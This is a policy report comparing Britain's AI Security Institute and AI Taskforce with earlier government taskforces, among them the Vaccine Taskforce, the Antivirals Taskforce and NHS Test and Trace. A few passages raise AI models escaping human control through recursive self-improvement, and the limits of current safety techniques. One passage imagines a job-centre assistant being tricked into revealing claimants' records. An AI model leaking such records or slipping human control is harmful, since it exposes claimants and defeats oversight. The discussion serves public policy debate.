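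AISI usually gets models before release because companies choose to share them. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, for example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of weaknesses this way, but that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need new legislation to get that power. It also cannot stop a release. It can warn the company and ministers, but the company decides what to do.

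In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers, which showed how fragile this arrangement is. The US government wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners received them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. By contrast, a company could not have withheld a vaccine from the MHRA and still sold it in Britain.

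A power to stop releases would offer limited protection, because many models come from abroad and people can download some of them freely. The AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If Britain had blocked a closed model because it was too good at hacking, attackers might have had something similar within half a year. The delay could still give hospitals and banks valuable time to repair their systems.

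Parliament could more easily give AISI a right to inspect models before companies sell them to British public bodies. As the customer, the government could also require this in its contracts without a new law.

### The tester and the promoter in one office

In July the UK moved AISI to the centre of government alongside the AI Taskforce, whose staff have good reasons to want AI products used. Several people have ties to both, including Narayan, who leads the taskforce and speaks for AISI's work as AI minister, and Ilott, who helped found AISI.

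On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would become both AISI's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. She gave up two full-time jobs, as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, because of personal circumstances, and also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She previously led OpenAI's governance team.

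Her new roles mix testing AI with promoting it less than her old ones did. While she was a senior manager at AISI, she also advised the Prime Minister, working on growth and the public sector and, according to Narayan, establishing AI growth zones. She now advises the taskforce on security, where her knowledge of AISI's findings is an obvious advantage.

Officials may still treat her involvement as AISI's approval. If she advises the taskforce on a product that AISI later tests, she should have no part in the test. Jonathan Van-Tam also held two roles in 2020, as a member of the Vaccine Taskforce's steering group and a senior medical adviser to the government. That was less of a problem because the MHRA judged vaccines independently of him, whereas AI has no equivalent regulator.

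The best argument for keeping AISI close to the Prime Minister is speed. Its leaders wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November about the dangers of faster AI development. The next day he read parts of their letter to MPs, and he had it published that afternoon. A regulator outside government might have waited weeks for a meeting. Narayan (2026) made a broader version of this argument in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, saying Burnham had given him a seat at the Cabinet table because keeping the country safe was the government's first responsibility.

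He had described the seat differently in the Cabinet Office's July announcement of the AI Taskforce, saying that AI now had a place in Cabinet so that Britain could rebuild its industry, protect itself and improve public services. Both descriptions can be true, but one minister may then have to choose between promoting AI and restraining it.

The other reading is that AISI now works under people who want AI to be used. Cavanaugh and Camilleri come closest to this view when they argue that the institute should not lead the public sector's adoption of AI, but their main reason is that doing so would overstretch its technical staff. The worry about independence is at least as serious. Even without ordering a tester to hide a finding, managers can ask for tests of other things or leave an awkward result out of the summary that reaches ministers.

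The November letter mainly criticised the state of the technology and put no decision by the AI Taskforce at risk, so it does not settle the matter. A harder test would come if Narayan had announced an AI assistant for every job centre and AISI then found that strangers could trick it into revealing claimants' records. Burnham would hear about the flaw quickly, but a delay would also embarrass him more than anyone else.

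Moving AISI out of the Cabinet Office would not solve this by itself. AISI used to be part of DSIT, which also promoted AI. The MHRA stayed independent in practice while it belonged to the health department, because it was protected by its expertise, its published reasons and its authority to refuse a product. AISI has the expertise, and the government could give it part of what it lacks by promising to publish its findings on any product the AI Taskforce recommends, removing only the details useful to attackers.

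### The Prime Minister's statement on human control

Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. That evening, No.10 published a two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

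He proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- People can control AI systems, tell when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

According to Byrne's published transcript, Burnham suggested that the independent experts could work inside the AI companies. The Prime Minister's Office wrote that he wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation of their models.

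He based much of this on AISI's letter. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun, as Self (2026) reported in *Burnham*. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They said there is no reliable evidence that these techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

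The same news report attributed to AISI a statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after reading out a passage in which AISI called the prospect highly uncertain. He may well be right, but the mix-up shows why the public needs to see the testers' own text as well as a politician's account of it, and Burnham deserves credit for publishing that text.

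Burnham's principles are so far voluntary. He asked companies to be transparent and offered to evaluate their models, but did not announce a law requiring them to accept. When Byrne asked whether companies would follow the principles, Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company may support rules in general and still object when AISI wants to delay its next product. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and a duty to share models before release would be a sensible place to start.

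The statement moved the government's attention towards risk but did not change the AI Taskforce's purpose. Burnham gave the new safety work to AISI and the cyber reviews to the Cabinet Secretary and the Department for Work and Pensions. His new Cabinet committee is to consider both opportunities and safety, so it may eventually ask the taskforce to do more on risk. Leung's post shows that the taskforce has had some interest in security since September.

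It would be better for the taskforce to handle only AI adoption and follow safety rules that someone else sets. If the same unit promoted AI and judged its dangers, ministers would hear a compromise instead of two honest opinions. MacNamara made a similar complaint about the COVID-19 Taskforce.

### Why a model is harder to approve than a vaccine

The MHRA approved each vaccine for a defined purpose, at a set dose and for people above a certain age. The trials tested that use directly by comparing illness among people who had the vaccine and people who did not. A company also needed permission to change how it made the vaccine.

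A general-purpose AI model has no single use to approve, because it can summarise a patient's notes, write software or look for weaknesses in a bank's computers. A safe result on one task is little evidence that it will be safe on the others. It also behaves differently depending on its instructions and the other systems it can reach. For example, a model that drafts letters is much less dangerous if it cannot send them.

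The model may also change after the test. Companies release new versions every few months, and if a department buys access over the internet, its supplier may withdraw the version the department tested. The new version will usually be better overall, but it could be worse at the department's particular task.

Vaccine trials can miss rare side effects, as they did with blood clots, and trials of AI models can miss rare errors. Suppose a benefits office tries a model on 1,000 old claims, and the model makes a serious mistake on one claim in 10,000. The office has only about a 10% chance of seeing such a mistake in its trial. If it then uses the model for a million claims a year, the model will make about 100 such mistakes annually, and the office will find them only if someone keeps checking.

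These difficulties suggest approving particular uses of AI rather than whole models. The MHRA already does something like this for software with a medical purpose, such as a program that looks for signs of cancer on a scan, because the law treats it as a medical device. A similar check on AI used in benefits or policing could cover one task and one version of the model, and the department would have to repeat the important tests when the version changed.

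AISI does not have enough staff to do this for every hospital and council. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest it could instead help set requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure. They also suggest that the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing companies, could certify private firms to do the tests. This is promising, but a firm that depends on AI suppliers for its income has a reason to be lenient. The public body buying the software should choose and pay the tester, and AISI should repeat a few tests itself.

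AI has one advantage over a vaccine, which can't be taken back once injected. A hospital can switch off a letter-drafting tool the same afternoon it finds a fault, so tools like that could start with a light check and close monitoring. A system that decides whether someone loses their benefits needs a much stricter check, because the claimant may already have missed the rent by the time anyone notices a mistake.

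## Other taskforces built to the same design, and how they fared

British governments have copied the Vaccine Taskforce several times, with mixed results. The 2023 AI taskforce grew into a respected research body, but it gave up the kind of work that the new AI Taskforce was set up to do. The Antivirals Taskforce had a chair from the drug industry and struggled to get its purchases approved. NHS Test and Trace, though not a copy of the Vaccine Taskforce, had an outside chair, the Prime Minister's backing and several times as much money, but it missed its main aim.

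### The 2023 AI taskforce

Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. A foundation model is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that people can apply to many tasks. The taskforce was to strengthen Britain's own capability in these models, encourage their use across the economy and make them safer. The government expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

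Sunak chose Ian Hogarth as chair in June. Hogarth had founded a concert-listings company and a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. Like Bingham, he was an investor who knew the field. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised him the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, although Bingham had no power to commit money.

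Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. Some AI investors will evidently accept this condition, but it is unclear from his case whether the AI Taskforce could recruit more junior people on the same terms.

By the time Hogarth started, the emphasis had moved towards safety, and the government said he would concentrate on safety research in the months before an international summit in Britain that autumn. It renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the summit in November. Officials at DSIT kept the work on new uses for AI in the public sector. The taskforce had therefore lost its responsibility for adoption about six months after it was announced, roughly when the first pilots were due.

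It did well at the narrower job. By Hogarth's account, the department employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. Within months he had recruited several well-known scientists, and the leading companies had promised early or priority access to their models. The focus narrowed further after his team became the institute. In 2025 the institute hired a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment as cementing the institute's focus on national security.

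Safety research probably took priority because a small team could do it without anyone else's cooperation. Hogarth needed researchers, computers and access to models, and he could get all three with money and the Prime Minister's backing. The summit also gave him a deadline. To put AI into hospitals, he would have needed the health department, the NHS and hundreds of managers to change their plans.

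Sunak's own interest in safety may also explain why the 2023 taskforce focused on it. If so, Burnham could keep the AI Taskforce on adoption simply by caring more about adoption. But Burnham has also turned towards safety since the autumn, and the 2023 taskforce is a warning that a unit with two jobs tends to do the one its Prime Minister is talking about.

The 2023 taskforce is good evidence that this design can bring scarce specialists into government quickly. It provides almost no evidence about adoption, because the government moved that work elsewhere before the taskforce had seriously tried it.

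### Taskforces for Covid-19 treatments

The health department set up two taskforces for drugs to treat Covid-19. The Therapeutics Taskforce began in April 2020 and had no outside chair. Its director, Charlotte Taylor, was a career official who had been working on Brexit. According to her evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she joined through a scheme that moved volunteers into pandemic work, at first for three months.

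Despite this modest start, Britain did very well at finding treatments. The RECOVERY trial, which Oxford University ran in NHS hospitals, showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Hallett cites an estimate that the drug had saved 22,000 people in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021. The taskforce deserves only part of the credit, because the trial began before it existed and relied on research networks built up over many years. Dexamethasone was also an old drug, so nobody had to build a factory or negotiate with a wary manufacturer to get it.

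Swinson (2025), in *Seventh Witness Statement of Clara Swinson*, writes that the Therapeutics Taskforce paid the management consultancy Oliver Wyman to develop a model for deciding which existing drugs to buy before the trials had finished. The model did not work for new drugs, so officials replaced it with a simple red, amber and green rating.

Boris Johnson announced the separate Antivirals Taskforce in April 2021. It aimed to have two antivirals, drugs that stop a virus from multiplying, available by the following winter for people to take at home. Swinson, the director general responsible for both taskforces, says the department modelled this one on the Vaccine Taskforce "in making use of external expertise where necessary". Bingham would have drawn a much broader lesson, because she had insisted on authority as well as expertise.

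The chair, Eddie Gray, had spent 40 years in the drug industry and had run GlaxoSmithKline's European pharmaceutical business. In his evidence to the Covid Inquiry, Gray (2025) says he was ready to start in early April, about 30 weeks before the drugs were due. Instead he had to apply, sit an interview and argue over his letter of appointment. He felt officials tried to weaken his authority in each new draft. He started on 1 June, when a quarter of that time had gone. Bingham, by contrast, had started 11 days after Hancock first asked her.

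Gray thinks an open competition was not worth the delay. He has a point, and his case makes it harder to criticise how Johnson chose Bingham. But an open competition need not take two months. The department could have advertised the job in March and interviewed the candidates in a week. Most of the argument seems to have been about Gray's powers rather than his suitability.

### How the antivirals money was decided

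The Treasury approved £621.5 million for antivirals in June 2021. Officials had based the figure on what Britain paid for flu drugs in the 2009 pandemic, which was a poor guide because those drugs were cheap, already on sale and available in large quantities. The new antivirals were scarce and still in trials, and their makers charged more because they expected the drugs to keep people out of hospital. In the same month, the US government agreed to pay $700 (about £500) per course for molnupiravir, one of the new antivirals.

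At that price, the whole budget would have bought about 1.2 million courses. The taskforce first estimated that treating people as widely as the original brief implied would cost £11.5 billion. Gray's team then limited the plan to people at high risk, using a patient ranking that an expert group had drawn up in June.

On 30 August Gray advised ministers to buy 1.8 million courses of molnupiravir and 250,000 of Pfizer's Paxlovid. The health department and the Treasury passed drafts back and forth, and Gray came to believe that officials had stopped arguing for what patients needed and were arguing only for what "the Treasury would accept". He wrote directly to the Health Secretary several times and then, on 15 September, to Johnson. No.10 approved 480,000 courses of molnupiravir on 26 September. With the Paxlovid, the total came to 730,000 courses, just over a third of what Gray had recommended.

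Two months later the Omicron variant appeared, and the government reversed itself. By 22 December it had bought another 4.25 million courses, more than twice the number it had considered excessive in September. The taskforce had two drugs under contract by winter, as Johnson had promised, but in November officials confirmed that Paxlovid would not be ready for patients until spring.

It is harder to say whether the Treasury was wrong. A large British study later found that antivirals helped people recover sooner but did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths. By then most people had been vaccinated, and Omicron caused milder illness. Buying fewer courses in September therefore did little harm. Most of the December order proved unnecessary, although it was a reasonable precaution when nobody knew how dangerous Omicron would be. Gray accepts that the smaller purchase did not harm the country,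 but he credits luck.

His complaints about the process are still convincing. The budget rested on an assumption that everybody soon knew was false, but he says nobody would reopen it. Of the 80 or 90 people on the taskforce, he found one with a PhD and a handful with science degrees. He praises the outside experts whom officials had found before he came. The staff worked hard, but he thinks many of them could not judge the advice they received, and he describes a "cultural fear of making a decision that might be wrong".

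Gray had expected the Cabinet Office to drive policy on antivirals, but he found that the Treasury pushed hardest and that health officials paid more attention to it. The AI Taskforce, as a Cabinet Office unit, may also have less influence than the Treasury if a hospital's AI budget depends on a Treasury official who has never met Vallance.

Other witnesses agreed that treatments came second to vaccines. At a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Adam Wagner, a barrister for the campaign group Clinically Vulnerable Families, called treatments "the poor relation to the vaccine programme". He cited Dix, who had seen less enthusiasm for buying antivirals, and Sajid Javid, Hancock's successor as Health Secretary. According to Wagner, Javid said that vaccines had an almost unlimited budget, while Treasury officials questioned even the clinical case for antivirals. Wagner spoke for people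 whom vaccines often failed to protect and naturally chose evidence that helped them, but Gray's dates and figures support his account.

Swinson, by contrast, calls treatments in the UK "a world-leading success", and Hallett lists finding an effective drug among the pandemic's success stories. Both are right about dexamethasone and the trials. Gray and Wagner are mostly describing the later effort to buy new drugs, in which the government copied the Vaccine Taskforce more closely but achieved less.

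### NHS Test and Trace

NHS Test and Trace is the most important comparison, because it shared more of the Vaccine Taskforce's famous features than any of the copies did. Johnson put Dido Harding in charge in May 2020, the same month he appointed Bingham. Harding had run the telecoms company TalkTalk, and at first she reported directly to Johnson. She was only partly an outsider, since she was a Conservative peer and already chaired NHS Improvement, which oversaw hospitals. The government set aside £37 billion for the programme over two years, about seven times the Vaccine Taskforce's first budget.

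Her organisation had to test people for the virus, find their close contacts and persuade them to stay at home. It was very good at testing. The UK's capacity rose from about 100,000 tests a day in May 2020 to more than 800,000 by January 2021.

The Public Accounts Committee was much less impressed with Test and Trace's results. In March 2021 it found no clear evidence of how effective the programme was overall, and could not tell whether its contribution to reducing infections justified the cost. In October it concluded that the programme had not achieved its main objective of helping to break chains of infection and let people return to a more normal life. People had registered results for only 96 million, or 14%, of the 691 million rapid tests sent out. The committee also criticised the programme's heavy use of consultants.

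Some of this criticism is unfair to Harding. People could use a rapid test without registering it, and the country would have been worse off without mass testing. She also had a far harder task than Bingham. A vaccine protects someone after a short appointment, but a positive test helps other people only if the infected person stays at home for days. Many could not afford to lose the pay, and no chair could have solved that problem through direct access to the Prime Minister.

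Test and Trace is a closer parallel to AI adoption than the Vaccine Taskforce is. Its managers bought laboratories, tests and call centres very quickly, but the benefit depended on what millions of people did next, as it does with AI tools.

### Copies in peacetime

In August 2022 Johnson promised £95 million for dementia research and said the government would use the Vaccine Taskforce's approach. The dementia work became one of several healthcare missions, alongside those on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction. It did not get its chairs until spring 2023. Dementia is also a poor fit for a short, intense campaign, since trials of a treatment usually take years.

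The government's mission control for clean power is closer to the AI Taskforce. The energy department set it up in July 2024, under Chris Stark, a former head of the independent climate watchdog, to help get nearly all of Britain's electricity from clean sources by 2030. Both bodies depend on planners, regulators and private companies that they do not control, but only mission control has a numerical target and a deadline.

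The clearest results from Stark's team so far are decisions. The government published an action plan within five months, and in December 2025 the grid operator reordered the queue for grid connections to favour projects that the country needed and were ready to build. This will be useful if it lasts, because speculative projects had blocked better ones for years. But the regulator and the previous government had already begun reforming the queue, so it is unclear how much the team added, and whether the 2030 target is met will be a better test of its work.

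The newest taskforce built to this design is the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID), which Keir Starmer launched in June 2026, two weeks before he resigned. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the unit will start with a few urgent problems, such as processing intelligence quickly and helping with military planning. It reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Sir Richard Knighton, who said he was determined it should not be "just another piece of window dressing".

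RAID has two advantages over the AI Taskforce. Its boss can give orders to the people who will use its tools, and the government has exempted it from some standard financial and procedural controls. The exemption is riskier than it sounds. Bingham's team at the Vaccine Taskforce had no such exemption and instead went through the ordinary checks faster. RAID must still follow the department's rules on the responsible use of AI, and it plans to set up a group of expert advisers, but neither will stop it from overpaying for software. The government has not yet published any results from RAID.

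### The Vaccine Taskforce after Bingham

Elliott and Bingham left in December 2020, and Sykes became chair in June 2021, two months after Dix resigned. The taskforce continued to buy well, ordering 95 million more doses from Pfizer and BioNTech between April and August 2021, and later 114 million from them and Moderna for 2022 and 2023. These orders supplied the booster campaigns. By then the taskforce knew which vaccines worked, so the job needed less scientific judgement and more skill in scheduling deliveries, which civil servants could do well.

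In August 2021 the taskforce became a joint unit of BEIS and the health department. The health department took over vaccine supply, while BEIS kept the work on manufacturing in Britain. Moving supply was sensible because the people who ordered the doses now worked for the department that used them. The taskforce closed in September 2022. The UK Health Security Agency took over supply as a permanent function, and the Office for Life Sciences took over manufacturing, according to the UK government's review.

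Splitting the taskforce's work made it harder for anyone to oversee all of it. The Health Security Agency inherited the contracts, but it can't fund outside research directly as the taskforce did. The Oxfordshire manufacturing centre went to Catalent, an American company that planned to spend about £120 million on it. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cites Dix's evidence on that project and on a failed attempt to get GlaxoSmithKline to make Covid-19 vaccines in Britain. However, Moderna agreed to a ten-year partnership that includes a British factory able to make up to 250 million doses.

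In December 2020, Bingham and Dix wrote a paper proposing a permanent vaccines agency with an independent chair from industry. The UK Health Security Agency notes that McTernan, who took over the unit as director general that month, appears not to have been aware of the paper.

The agency opposes their idea. It told the Covid Inquiry that its own vaccine unit should not be seen as "a rebadged VTF" (Vaccine Taskforce), because in normal times the unit has to prepare for many diseases rather than buy products against one. It argued that a separate agency would duplicate existing work, cost a great deal and have to manage conflicts of interest among people on loan from industry. The agency was defending its own role, but its objections are fair, especially the one about cost. It also has a laboratory centre with more than 200 scientists, although core government funding covers only 30% of the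 centre's budget.

Ministers cancelled the Valneva contract in September 2021. In January 2023 they cancelled the Novavax contract and decided to seek the return of $112.5 million. Bingham and Dix believe this damaged the goodwill the taskforce had built up with companies. Van-Tam disagrees, and the agency says companies are still very willing to work with Britain. Ministers could hardly ignore such a large sum, but small companies may remember the episode if a government asks them to take risks again.

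Hallett wants future pandemic plans to include specialist taskforces for vaccines and treatments, so that the government can set them up quickly. She warned in April 2026 that the country must maintain the capability it had before the pandemic and "must not allow it to wither". A month earlier, the UK government had promised in *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* to "rebuild pandemic readiness", which suggests some of that readiness had already been lost.

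The treatment taskforces left an even less certain legacy. The department merged them in April 2022 and closed the combined unit the following year. A few months before the closure, the Antivirals and Therapeutics Taskforce's *Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2022) made ten recommendations for using antivirals in the next pandemic, and the taskforce's staff were still looking for somebody in government to take them on. The AI Taskforce will have a worse version of this problem, because a vaccine contract ends, but a hospital that depends on an AI tool will need someone to maintain the tool and renegotiate its price for as long as doctors use it.

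### Features that successes and failures share

The features that ministers most often praise appear in the disappointing cases as well as the successful ones.

| Body | Outside chair | Reported to the Prime Minister | Money announced or approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Taskforce | Yes, from biotechnology | Yes | £5.2 billion at first | Secured vaccines early |
| 2023 AI taskforce | Yes, from technology investment | Yes | £100 million at first | Built a strong safety research team; lost its work on adoption |
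| Antivirals Taskforce | Yes, from the drug industry | No | £621.5 million | Bought two drugs, late and after long arguments |
| NHS Test and Trace | Partly | Yes, at first | £37 billion over two years | Built mass testing; missed its main objective |
| AI Taskforce | Partly | Yes | None | Too early to say |

Four or five cases with different tasks are too few to prove any theory of what works, but they are enough to rule out the simplest one, that an outside chair with direct access to the Prime Minister and plenty of money will produce results. Test and Trace had all three in some form. The Antivirals Taskforce had a chair with at least as much industry experience as Bingham, but he lacked her authority, and most of the people around him lacked scientific training.

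The cases differ more clearly in how much their leaders could achieve by themselves. Once Bingham had signed up a vaccine maker, or Hogarth had hired a researcher, they were most of the way to their goal. Harding still needed millions of people to stay at home. The dexamethasone trial suggests another difference, because its researchers were building on hospitals and networks that already worked.

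Ministers who study only the Vaccine Taskforce risk survivorship bias. Because it succeeded, everything about it seems to have helped, including habits that made no difference.

Luck also makes it harder to judge the design by its results. If BEIS's June 2020 estimate of a 26% to 77% chance of success was right, a taskforce with the same people making the same decisions had a 23% to 74% chance of failing. Vallance told the Covid Inquiry that if it had failed, people would "have lambasted" it as a waste of public money. Nobody would then have modelled an AI unit on it, even though Bingham would have done her job just as well.
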